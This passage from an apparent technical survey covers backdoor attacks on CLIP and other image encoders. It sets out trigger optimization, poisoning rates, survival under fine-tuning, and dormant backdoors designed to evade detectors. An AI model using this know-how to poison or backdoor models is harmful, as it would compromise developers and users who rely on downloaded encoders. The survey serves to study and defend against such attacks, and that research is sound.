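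The zero-shot result on house numbers (SVHN) is not very informative, because an accuracy of 11.73% on ten digits is barely better than guessing and the clean model already classified more than half of the triggered images as "zero". The result on traffic signs (GTSRB) is much more informative. That classifier is also poor, with an accuracy of about 30%, but the trigger raised the share of images classified as "stop sign" from 1.96% to 99.82%. Low accuracy therefore gives no protection as long as the classifier recognizes the reference image. On STL10, the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the zero-shot classifier and by only 0.4 for the trained classifier. This fits the argument about fixed text vectors, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

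ImageNet is a harder test because the classifier must choose among descriptions of 1,000 classes. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran BadEncoder on two of OpenAI's CLIP models and excluded images that already belonged to the target class. The zero-shot ASR was 99.38% for the model with a vision transformer as its image encoder and 98.01% for the one with a ResNet-50. CleanCLIP, a defense that fine-tunes the model on clean image–caption pairs, reduced both figures to below 0.1%, but a developer who uses the downloaded model as it is does not get this protection.

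### Planting image–caption pairs in the training data

The second route requires no access to the model. Carlini and Terzis added a few pairs of their own to two collections of captioned web images, then trained CLIP models from scratch on them. The collections were Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. The image encoder was a ResNet-50. They tested each model as a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and with a linear probe trained on the feature vectors of 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

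Carlini and Terzis's simpler attack aims to make the classifier mislabel one particular photograph. They chose a photograph and a wrong class at random, say "basketball", and paired the photograph with various captions about basketball. The captions can come from the training data or from the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification. Three such pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions, or 0.0001% of the data, made the zero-shot classifier give the chosen wrong label 40% of the time. On YFCC, 15 pairs, the same fraction, succeeded 20% of the time. Each success rate comes from 32 separately trained models.

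A universal trigger, meant to work on any picture, took about a hundred times as many pairs. The attacker puts the same small checkerboard patch on many different photographs and gives them all captions about the target class. The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, or about half a percent of the picture. With 300 poisoned pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01% of the data, the zero-shot ASR was about 50%. The model can memorize a single photograph, but to respond to a trigger it presumably has to learn that the patch, not the rest of the picture, predicts the caption. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

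Attacks that start from an already trained CLIP model often have higher reported success rates, but also use far more poisoned data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP on data in which 10% of the images carried a trigger. Four kinds of trigger had attack success rates between 97% and 99.5% on STL10. The 10% poisoning rate is a thousand times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis reached 50% success, and an attacker who can only post pictures on the web could hardly poison that much of the data.

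Training 32 models for every setting is expensive, so Carlini and Terzis also used a cheaper measure: how similar the trigger makes unrelated images to one another. At the 0.01% poisoning rate, two images with the trigger had a mean cosine similarity of 0.78. Two ordinary images typically have a similarity of about 0.1, with a spread small enough that the difference amounts to five standard deviations. They call this difference, counted in standard deviations, the backdoor z-score, and used it to vary the conditions of the attack:

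- **Position of the patch.** With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch that was always in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave almost zero. Above 300 pairs the order reversed. Random positions worked better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a test image.
- **Size of the patch.** A patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, but one of 4 by 4 pixels was already enough for the attack to start working.
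- **Size of the model.** Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.
- **Size of the dataset.** With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 pairs, it weakened once the training set had more than a million.

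The last result suggests that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the data. If so, a larger dataset would do little to dilute the poison. But the result does not show that 300 pairs would be enough to backdoor a model trained on 400 million. The attack weakened at 75 pairs, which shows that dilution does set in at some point, and the largest dataset compared was less than a hundredth the size of OpenAI's.

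### A trigger tied to a concept

A model trained on image-text pairs can fit a false caption by moving the image's vector toward the caption's, the caption's vector toward the image's, or both, whereas a supervised model can fit a false label in only one way. The attacker gets a visual backdoor only if the image encoder changes. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions. Fitting them all by changing the text encoder would require moving every caption's vector, so it is simpler to move the images' vectors.

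In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) swapped encoders between a clean and a poisoned CLIP model to find which encoder held the backdoor. They reproduced the poisoning attack starting from OpenAI's weights and tested it on the ten classes of CIFAR10. The attack success rate was 99.99% with the poisoned image encoder and clean text encoder, but 9.94% with the reverse pairing, about the same as with two clean encoders. The backdoor was almost entirely in the image encoder. The test is less conclusive for a model trained from scratch, because its text vectors are still changing when training reaches the poisoned pairs.

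Captions also only loosely determine where a triggered image lands in feature space. BadEncoder pulls every triggered image toward one chosen vector, whereas the captions in a poisoning attack have many different vectors and so pull triggered images toward a region. The similarity of 0.78 shows that the triggered images clearly cluster but do not collapse into a single point. If many vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of 0.78, the squared length of their mean is also about 0.78, so the average cosine between a triggered image and the direction they share is the square root of that, about 0.88. The same calculation gives about 0.32 for ordinary images.

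Triggered images can also cluster tightly without being close to the target's description, because similarity is measured only among the images themselves. Carlini and Terzis treat the z-score as a direct measure of attack success because two similar images are likely to receive the same label, but that label need not be the target.

This looseness may explain a result that Carlini and Terzis leave unexplained. When they attacked a single photograph, the linear probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. With a universal trigger, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable even when the probe was not. Poisoned pairs train the encoder to match triggered images with captions, and a zero-shot classifier also compares images with captions. A probe draws its boundaries between photographs, which may differ in ways that captions do not express.

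For example, suppose each feature vector has two numbers. The first differs between trucks and dogs in both captions and photographs, while the second differs only in photographs. Truck photographs are at (0.3, 0.6) and dog photographs at (−0.3, −0.6). The poisoned captions affect only the first number, so a dog photograph with the trigger moves to (0.3, −0.6). The zero-shot classifier uses only the first number and labels the photograph "truck". A probe that adds the two numbers gets −0.3 and still labels it "dog".

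The probe's classes may also differ from the concept in the captions. If the captions are about trucks in general and the probe only separates vehicles from animals, the trigger will probably still produce "vehicle". If the probe separates fire engines, tow trucks and pickups, the cluster of triggered images may span several classes, and the attacker cannot predict which class a given image will get. An attacker who wants the probe to output "tow truck" has to use captions about tow trucks from the start, whereas BadEncoder's attacker only needs a photograph of one.

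When the classes match the captions, a classifier trained on the frozen encoder can inherit the backdoor completely. In the CIFAR10 experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the attack success rate was 100% for both the zero-shot classifier and a classifier trained on the poisoned encoder's features. The gap that Carlini and Terzis found therefore does not always appear, though it may well be more common when there is little poisoned data and the task has a thousand classes.

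CLIP is also used for search, ranking pictures by their similarity to a text query or captions by their similarity to a picture. In search, the attack success rate was only 0.01%, both for the same poisoned model and for a model with the BadEncoder backdoor. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that succeeds in one use of an encoder may not succeed in another. The figure is surprisingly low, since search still relies on the image encoder, and a picture with the trigger should rank as more similar to the target's description. It may depend on which pictures, if any, carried the trigger. To control text searches, an attacker can put a backdoor in the text encoder instead. Xiang and colleagues built one activated by a nonsense word in the query, and it had almost no effect on classifiers that use only the image encoder.

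### Where in the image encoder the backdoor sits

Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information between patches, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each patch separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so researchers can break the final feature vector down into these contributions and see which change when the trigger is present.

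He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, did this for several attacks and found that the location depends on the trigger. Small patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, most of them in the last layer. Faint patterns spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. This division makes sense because attention heads move information between parts of the image, and a small trigger in one corner needs that to influence the whole image's vector. A pattern that covers the whole image is already present in every part. Some heads in the last layer were unaffected and kept their ordinary roles, such as representing color or location.

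The attacks also differ in the kind of image change that activates them. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders, one with a patch trigger and one with a whole-image trigger. Without using the real trigger or the target class, they searched for changes to clean images that moved the feature vectors as far as possible. For the encoder with the whole-image trigger, faint changes across the picture raised the target class's probability by 30.6 percentage points, and an optimized patch raised it by 0.03 points. For the encoder with the patch trigger, the optimized patch raised it by 3.4 points and the faint changes raised it by 0.1 points.

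Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C2 Attack*, looked at what individual heads respond to. They fine-tuned a large CLIP image encoder as a CIFAR10 classifier, once on clean data and once on data with a BadNets-style patch and false labels. They then used an algorithm to describe each head by the five concepts that best match its output. In the clean model, adding the patch left at least four of the five concepts unchanged in each of the four heads they list. In the backdoored model, two of the heads switched to five entirely different concepts, a third kept only one, and the fourth did not change. Of the two heads from the last layer, one changed completely and the other not at all, which agrees with the finding by He and colleagues that the damage is selective. But all four heads come from the last few layers, so the results don't establish that earlier layers are free of the backdoor.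 The concepts are also only a rough guide to what a head does, since they include "bedclothes" and "minibike" for a dataset of animals and vehicles.

Earlier layers do seem to matter for some triggers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a backdoor as a direction in the network's internal vectors that is easy to find if the trigger is known. Vision transformers usually collect information about the whole image in one extra vector, the class token. The backdoor direction reached the class token in earlier layers with subtle triggers, such as a slight warping of the image, than with a fixed patch. Changing the weights so that their outputs had no component along this direction removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

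The backdoor's location within the encoder makes no difference to a zero-shot classifier or a linear probe, since both receive only the encoder's summed output, but it could matter to a developer who fine-tunes part of the encoder. Retraining the last layer would change the heads that a patch trigger mostly relies on, but not most of the MLPs that carry a whole-image trigger.

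## Which backdoors survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an encoder changes the function that produced the feature collision, so a backdoor that would pass to a model built on the frozen encoder may not survive. Published results range from complete loss of the backdoor to no loss. They vary partly because the attacks differ and partly because the researchers fine-tuned in different ways.

### What counts as survival

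Suppose a victim downloads a backdoored encoder and trains it on clean data. Three choices matter most: the set of layers U that the victim updates, the learning rate η, which scales each change to the weights, and the number of epochs E, or passes through the training data. The same choices applied to a clean encoder give the baseline. What survives is the difference between the two attack success rates:

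$$S(U,\eta,E)=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}}(U,\eta,E)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}}(U,\eta,E)$$

A backdoor can survive one combination of U, η and E and disappear under another, so the claim that it "survives fine-tuning" is not very informative without their values.

Few papers report the baseline, which is the share of images with the trigger that a classifier would assign to the attacker's target class without a backdoor. If the classifier is accurate and the trigger has no effect, the baseline is about 10% on CIFAR10 and about 3% on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains photos of 37 cat and dog breeds. It may be higher for an optimized trigger.

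Jin and colleagues sometimes report a "net increase", the share of images that a model assigns to the target with the trigger minus the share without it. After fine-tuning on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one group of their models assigned 10.37% of images to the target digit with the trigger and 10.32% without it, so the backdoor was gone. Like the flip rate, the net increase still has to be compared with a clean encoder's.

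The amount of training in an epoch also depends on the size of the dataset. Twenty epochs expose the encoder to a million training images on CIFAR10, counting repeats, but only 73,600 on Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has 3,680 training images.

### Why the margin condition no longer guarantees inheritance

With a frozen encoder, the reference image and the triggered image have fixed feature vectors r and z, and the attacker succeeds if the target's margin at r exceeds ‖d‖‖z − r‖. Fine-tuning replaces all of these quantities. Write $r_T$ and $z_T$ for the vectors of the same two images after T training steps, and $d_T$ and $m_T$ for the new classifier's weight difference and margin. The condition is now

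$$m_T(r_T)>\lVert d_T\rVert\,\lVert z_T-r_T\rVert$$

The attacker chose only the starting distance, ‖z₀ − r₀‖. If training moves each vector by at most ρ, the final distance can be as large as ‖z₀ − r₀‖ + 2ρ. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the triggered vector was about 0.36 from the reference, and the condition allowed up to 0.48. If the classifier stayed the same, the guarantee would no longer hold once ρ exceeded about 0.06. The trigger might still work at larger values of ρ, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

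Clean training tends to move target images away from the class boundary, which helps the attacker by raising the margin at the reference. But the training set contains no triggered images, so the loss does not directly keep $z_T$ close to $r_T$. Fine-tuning can undo even an exact collision. A triggered cat and a truck produce different activations inside the encoder, even though the released weights map both to the same output, so changing the weights generally moves the two outputs in different directions. The collision survives if the two images already have identical activations at a layer that comes before every layer the victim updates, which is the case covered by the lemma of Yao and colleagues.

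How far the vectors move depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Jin and colleagues derive a limit for plain gradient descent. Let γ be the size of the gradient at the released weights, and let L limit how quickly the gradient changes nearby. After T steps the weights have moved by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{L}\Big((1+\eta L)^T-1\Big)\approx\gamma\,\eta\,T\quad\text{when }\eta L T\text{ is small.}$$

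Early in training, a learning rate ten times lower allows about ten times as many steps for the same drift. An encoder that already suits the victim's task also has a smaller γ and needs to change less. For long runs, the limit grows exponentially and becomes almost uninformative. It also does not cover Adam, an optimizer many developers use, which rescales each weight's gradient.

### The early attacks

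The latent backdoor fails if fine-tuning updates any layer before the one that holds it. In the face recognition task of Yao and colleagues, that was layer 14 of 16. Jin and colleagues cite this result as a drop in attack success rate from 99% to 0% when all layers are tuned, although tuning a single earlier layer was enough. In their own test on RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, the latent backdoor had an attack success rate of 2.26% after full fine-tuning, close to the 2.22% expected from random guessing.

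Updating more layers also made the student model less accurate, because the training set stayed the same size and the model overfitted. Developers with little data therefore have a reason to freeze most of the network, and attackers could count on them doing so. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) still assumed that the attacker knows which layers will stay frozen, but they tried to place the backdoor in neurons whose weights hardly change during fine-tuning.

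BadEncoder doesn't need any particular layer to stay frozen, but its original tests all used a frozen encoder. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested BadEncoder and two other attacks, NeuBA and their own TransTroj, under full fine-tuning. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, all pretrained on ImageNet. They updated all weights for 20 epochs with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001 for the convolutional networks and 0.00001 for the transformer. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

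| Attack and encoder | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | GTSRB | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 | Oxford-IIIT Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 9.81% | 1.12% | 5.75% | 1.04% | 26.87% | 81.28% |
| BadEncoder, VGG-11 | 9.64% | 3.81% | 5.71% | 58.99% | 33.59% | 75.14% |
| BadEncoder, ViT-B/16 | 0.09% | 0.41% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| NeuBA, ResNet-18 | 13.74% | 4.62% | 7.71% | 9.85% | 2.92% | 4.47% |
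| NeuBA, VGG-11 | 57.17% | 49.35% | 53.29% | 63.88% | 48.69% | 60.53% |
| NeuBA, ViT-B/16 | 81.95% | 78.19% | 67.91% | 64.92% | 56.30% | 64.98% |
| TransTroj, ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% | 99.73% |
| TransTroj, VGG-11 | 99.51% | 100% | 94.03% | 93.95% | 91.47% | 99.07% |
| TransTroj, ViT-B/16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.36% | 99.80% | 100% |

BadEncoder's ASR ended below 10% in 13 of 18 cases. On CIFAR10, its rates with ResNet-18 and VGG-11 are what a trigger with no effect would produce. The transformer's rate was 0.09%, far below 10%, so the trigger apparently still changed the model's answers, but toward some class other than the target. Much the same happened when Jia and colleagues used reference images that the classifier mislabeled. Wang, Liu and colleagues list no ASR for BadEncoder with these encoders frozen, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from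 fine-tuning and how much from a backdoor that never worked properly.

The rates on Oxford-IIIT Pet are probably high because the dataset is small, which makes 20 epochs relatively little training, and because ImageNet also contains many breeds of dogs and cats, so an encoder pretrained on it has less to learn. These causes can't explain all the results, since Caltech 101 is also small, with about 7,000 training images of everyday objects and animals, and there the ASR was 58.99% for VGG-11 but 1.04% for ResNet-18.

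NeuBA ties each trigger to a feature vector that the attacker defines in advance, without using a picture of the target class. After fine-tuning, that vector is classified as one of the new task's classes, which may not be the one the attacker wants. A few triggers can cover both classes of a two-class task, but when there are many classes, the attacker may have several triggers and still none that produces the desired label. Wang, Liu and colleagues had to extend the attack to tasks with more than two classes, and its success varied widely between encoders and also changed during training. In one run on Caltech 256, the attack success rate was 97.33% after the second epoch and 46.32% after the twelfth.

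The NeuBA results are hard to compare with the rest of the table. The accuracy of a model built on a clean encoder should not depend on the attack. But for ResNet-18 on Oxford-IIIT Pet, the table lists this accuracy as 60.43% in the NeuBA comparison and 88.09% in the other two. The NeuBA runs must have used different clean models or a different training procedure.

Jin and colleagues also tested NeuBA under full fine-tuning, but counted any wrong answer as a success. On RESISC its ASR fell from 97.81% to 7.46%. This drop is weak evidence that fine-tuning removed the backdoor, because before fine-tuning the model was right on only 7.52% of clean images and so got most images wrong with or without the trigger. The results are easier to interpret on UC Merced, another set of aerial photographs, where the fine-tuned ResNet-50 misclassified 12.30% of clean images and 12.71% of triggered ones,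 so the trigger had almost no effect.

### TransTroj and triggers that resemble the target

Wang, Liu and colleagues suspected that hand-made triggers fail because nothing like them appears in the victim's data. A white square in the corner activates features that ordinary training images seldom use, so fine-tuning does little to preserve the encoder's response to it. They therefore choose a trigger whose features in the clean encoder already resemble those of the target class.

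The attack has two stages. The attacker first downloads ten pictures of the target class, such as sunflowers, and averages their feature vectors to get a reference vector r. Keeping the clean encoder F fixed, the attacker then searches for a single pattern t that brings other images close to r when added to them:

$$\max_t\ \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\cos\big(F(x\oplus t),\,r\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert t\rVert_\infty\le 10$$

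Here $D_s$ is the shadow dataset of 50,000 unlabeled ImageNet images. The constraint keeps t from changing any pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the trigger is faint, though it covers the whole image. In the second stage the attacker keeps t fixed and changes the encoder's weights, much as in BadEncoder, to bring the vectors of triggered images still closer to r while leaving those of clean images nearly unchanged.

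If the clean encoder recognizes sunflowers by certain internal features, the optimized pattern activates many of the same ones. When a victim's task includes sunflowers, fine-tuning on real sunflower images tends to preserve those features and reinforce their link to the label, which the trigger relies on. Wang, Liu and colleagues go further and write that fine-tuning leaves the initial similarity unaltered because that similarity does not depend on the backdoor. This seems too strong, since the similarity depends on the clean encoder's weights, which fine-tuning also changes.

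In the main comparison, TransTroj's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 91.47% in all 18 cases. It also stayed stable during training, and the largest decline Wang, Liu and colleagues describe was on Caltech 101, from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth. Clean accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the clean encoder's, but on Oxford-IIIT Pet it fell by about 3.5 points for both VGG-11 and the transformer. One ResNet-18 could also carry five triggers for five targets, each meant for a different downstream task, with an ASR of at least 98.21% on every task.

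To test the role of the trigger, Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on ResNet with other patterns and "sunflower" as the target:

| Trigger | CIFAR100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 50 by 50 pixels | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Faint stripes over the whole image | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Random noise over the whole image | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Optimized pattern | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

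Only the optimized pattern worked on all three tasks, which supports the paper's explanation. But the stripes reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.61% on Caltech 101 without any optimization, and the patch reached 68.84% on CIFAR100. Resemblance to the target apparently makes survival more reliable but is not necessary. The noise was also at a disadvantage because its pixel values stayed within 5 of zero, while those of the optimized pattern could reach 10. Strength matters, since lowering the optimized pattern's limit from 10 to 3 considerably reduced the ASR on Caltech 256.

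A more serious gap is that Wang, Liu and colleagues report no baseline for how often the trigger fools a model fine-tuned from a clean encoder. A faint pattern that moves many different images toward one class in a clean encoder is very close to a universal adversarial perturbation, and it might also fool a model fine-tuned from that encoder. Part of TransTroj's success may therefore come from an ordinary weakness of the clean encoder, in which case downloading an untampered copy would only partly protect the victim.

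Their experiments with CLIP are especially useful because they put the same attack through three kinds of reuse on the same tasks.

| Use of the CLIP encoder | CIFAR100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained classifier, frozen encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 98.85% | 99.11% |

Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The learning rate was again 0.00001, and a victim who used a higher one would change the encoder's weights more. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the second kind of reuse linear probing, although their classifier had two hidden layers.

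A stronger test is to discard some of the encoder's weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the weights in the last layers of a backdoored ResNet-18 with random values before fine-tuning it on Oxford-IIIT Pet, with the dog breed Samoyed as the target. The ASR stayed high until they replaced the last four of the 17 convolutional layers, when it fell from 99.73% to 32.92%. Accuracy also fell, from 88.33% to 79.49%, so this method substantially reduces accuracy without fully removing the backdoor. The result also suggests that triggered images already resemble the target well before the encoder's output, since fine-tuning retrained the replaced layers on clean data alone.

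### BadCLIP and BadCLIP++

With CLIP, a victim can also continue training on image–caption pairs and then use the result as a zero-shot classifier. This fine-tuning keeps the original contrastive task, and attackers have designed backdoors to survive it. BadCLIP (2024) optimizes a visible patch so that the embeddings of images containing it are close to those of both descriptions and pictures of the target. BadCLIP++ (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends that attack with a patch that looks like a QR code and covers about half a percent of the image. It optimizes the patch so that the embeddings of triggered images form a tight cluster near the target class.

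CLIP is then trained on 500,000 image–caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. An attacker who controls this training can add two more terms to the loss. One brings each poisoned image's embedding closer to its caption's, and the other penalizes changes to weights that matter for clean inputs.

Liang and colleagues argue that, near the released weights, clean fine-tuning and backdoor training push the model in compatible directions. Let $g_{bd}$ be the gradient of a backdoor loss, which is low when triggered images match the target's description. Let $g_{ft}$ be the gradient of the victim's clean loss. The victim takes the step $-\eta g_{ft}$, which changes the backdoor loss by at most

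$$-\eta\,\langle g_{bd},g_{ft}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}C\eta^2\lVert g_{ft}\rVert^2$$

where C limits the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the dot product is positive and η is small enough, the first term outweighs the second, and a step of clean training makes the backdoor slightly stronger.

The proof that the gradients do not oppose each other begins with feature vectors. Let u point from the average non-target image to the average target image, and let Δ point from the average target image to the average triggered image. Liang and colleagues take u as the direction of the clean gradient in feature space and u + Δ as the direction of the backdoor gradient. Then

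$$\langle u,\,u+\Delta\rangle\ \ge\ \lVert u\rVert\big(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

This is positive if the triggered images lie closer to the target class than the target class lies to the others. Extending the result to the weights requires the stricter condition ‖u‖ > k‖Δ‖, where k measures how unevenly small weight changes move the features in different directions. If feature vectors have length 1, ‖u‖ cannot exceed 2, so with a k of 100 the average triggered image would have to lie within 0.02 of the average target image.

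The proof also assumes that the losses are smooth near the released weights, that each step of fine-tuning is small and stays in that region, and that the gradient of the clean loss points toward the target class, although most of a victim's captions have nothing to do with bananas. Perhaps the most questionable step is using the same matrix for clean and triggered images to convert weight changes into feature changes. This in effect assumes that fine-tuning moves both kinds of image alike, and the main reason a collision might not survive is that fine-tuning may move them differently. The result also limits only the backdoor loss, although Liang and colleagues present it as a limit on the ASR.

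The measurements for BadCLIP++ support a weaker claim, that the two gradients are nearly at right angles with a slight tendency to agree. Their average cosine was 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees, and the cosine was positive in 75% of batches. After clean fine-tuning, the average was 0.045 and the cosine was positive in 92% of batches. For BadCLIP, the average was about zero and the cosine was positive in only 42% of batches, yet that backdoor also survived fine-tuning fairly well. Agreement between the gradients may help a backdoor last, but it can't be the only reason.

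The next table shows zero-shot ASR on ImageNet before and after fine-tuning on clean data. All the attacks target CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. "BadNets-style" means a simple patch with false captions.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets-style | 97.00% | 64.52% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 53.21% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% |

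The same fine-tuning lowered a clean model's accuracy from 59.69% to 55.38%, so it changed the encoder noticeably. BadCLIP++ also kept an attack success rate of 99.98% after the CleanCLIP defense.

Much of this persistence requires the attacker to control training. An attacker who only supplies poisoned pairs, without the two extra loss terms, had an ASR of 93.41% after ordinary fine-tuning, barely above BadCLIP's. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was 81.13%, compared with 89.60% for BadCLIP. The data-only version is stealthier because its captions mix the target's description into the original text instead of replacing it. This change alone had cut BadCLIP's ASR from 98.81% to 63.22% before any fine-tuning.

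A backdoor that survives further contrastive training can still fail on other downstream tasks. Liang and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen encoders and measured an ImageNet ASR of 87.43% for BadCLIP++ and 76.00% for BadCLIP. None of the other eleven attacks exceeded 1.4%, even though several had a zero-shot ASR above 95% with the same encoder. On CIFAR10, the rates were 47.80% for BadCLIP++ and 8.06% for BadCLIP. Carlini and Terzis had earlier found the same kind of gap between zero-shot classifiers and probes.

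When a dataset lacked the target class, Liang and colleagues counted predictions of a related class instead. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the target was "dog" or a related category, they report a 72.91% success rate for BadCLIP++. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 25 of the 37 breeds are dogs. If any dog breed counted as a success, a trigger with no effect would score about 68%. An attack with almost no zero-shot effect scored 67.95%.

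BadCLIP++ remained mostly effective in text-to-image search. After CleanCLIP fine-tuning on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, its attack success rate (ASR) for the top search result was 96.62%, compared with 58.90% for BadCLIP and 0.31% for BadEncoder. On SBU, another captioned set, BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ both exceeded 98%.

### Comparing attacks across ways of reuse

The table below collects the main ASR results. "Untested" means none of the studies compared here reports a figure. The last column covers CLIP models that researchers fine-tuned on clean image–caption pairs and then used as zero-shot classifiers.

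| Attack | Zero-shot | Trained classifier, frozen encoder | Part of the encoder updated | Full fine-tuning on labeled images | Fine-tuning on image–caption pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | Not applicable | 97–100% | 0% if a layer before the backdoor changes | 0–2% | Not applicable |
| BadEncoder | 89–100% | 95–100% in original tests; 1.4% in one retest | Untested | 0.1–81% | 53% |
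| NeuBA | Untested | Untested | Untested | 3–82% | Untested |
| TransTroj | 100% | 100% | Untested | 91–100% | Untested |
| BadCLIP | 99% | 8–76% | Untested | Untested | 92.5% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 48–87% | Untested | Untested | 99.99% |

The last two columns do not support a ranking of TransTroj against BadCLIP++, because full fine-tuning on labeled images trains the encoder on a new task, while training on more captions continues the old one and probably changes the encoder less. BadEncoder's 53% in the last column does not show that it survives better on CLIP either, since the encoder, the target and the training task all differ from those in the tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues.

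The comparison of BadEncoder with TransTroj is fairer, because both attacks were tested with the same clean models and fine-tuning. But the triggers differed, and TransTroj's optimized pattern over the whole image has an advantage over BadEncoder's fixed patch. That advantage is a legitimate part of the attack, but without a clean baseline we can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the altered weights. NeuBA's variation across encoders is even harder to interpret. Its attack success rates were highest on the transformer, which had a learning rate one-tenth that of the other encoders, although they were also much higher on VGG-11 than on ResNet-18, and those two had the same learning rate.

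BadEncoder's 1.4% ASR with a linear probe conflicts with the ASR above 99% that Jia and colleagues found for classifiers trained on top of CLIP. Liang and colleagues used a different target and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but those differences alone don't seem enough to explain the gap. Liang and colleagues' version of BadEncoder also had a zero-shot ASR of only 88.97%, so its collision may have been weaker from the start.

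## Dormant backdoors that fine-tuning activates

The attacks compared so far all have an effect in the encoder as released. Anyone who knows the trigger can detect the backdoor by adding the trigger to an image and checking whether the feature vector moves toward the target class. This check misses a dormant backdoor because the attacker suppresses its effect before publishing the weights. The effect returns when the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

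### Active, latent and dormant

Papers use "dormant" and "finetuning-activated" loosely. Yao and colleagues describe their latent backdoor as dormant until the victim adds the target class. Li, Wang and colleagues group the latent backdoor with "hibernated" backdoors in *Dormant Backdoor*, and Jin and colleagues count it among "finetuning-activated" attacks. These attacks are easier to tell apart by what a triggered image does in the released model.

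| Backdoor | Feature vector of a triggered image | Label of a triggered image | Effect of the victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Near the target class | The target | May weaken the backdoor |
| Latent | Near the target class | Cannot be the target, which has no label yet | Adds the missing label |
| Dormant | Ordinary | Ordinary | Undoes the suppression |

Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, draw the line between latent and dormant in the same place. A latent backdoor gives triggered images clearly different internal features even before the victim adds the target class, whereas a dormant one behaves normally with the trigger present. If f is the released model and ft(f, D) is what the victim gets by fine-tuning it on clean data D, their attacker wants

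$$\mathrm{ASR}(f)\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ASR}(\mathrm{ft}(f,D))\ \text{as high as possible,}$$

for some small ε, with good clean accuracy in both models.

In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues ran seven detectors on several attacks. Only one, which examines intermediate features, detected the latent backdoor, and none detected the dormant backdoor that they had designed themselves.

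Active and latent backdoors differ little in a bare encoder. An encoder such as BadEncoder's has no labels, so its backdoor is in a sense latent until someone attaches a classifier. Dormancy is a stronger property, because a linear probe that includes the target class should not expose a dormant backdoor, whereas it exposes a latent one without any change to the encoder.

### An encoder that passes every test on the day of download

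Suppose a developer downloads an encoder with a ready-made classifier and, though this is unlikely, knows the trigger. She measures clean accuracy, which looks normal whichever type of backdoor is present. She then adds the trigger to some pictures and checks the predicted labels, which would expose an active backdoor but not a latent one. Finally, she compares feature vectors with and without the trigger, which would also expose a latent backdoor. An encoder with a dormant backdoor passes all three tests.

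Security test results from before fine-tuning may be correct for the weights tested, but fine-tuning changes those weights. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises users to evaluate a model's security again after fine-tuning it. A developer could fine-tune a trial copy and test it.

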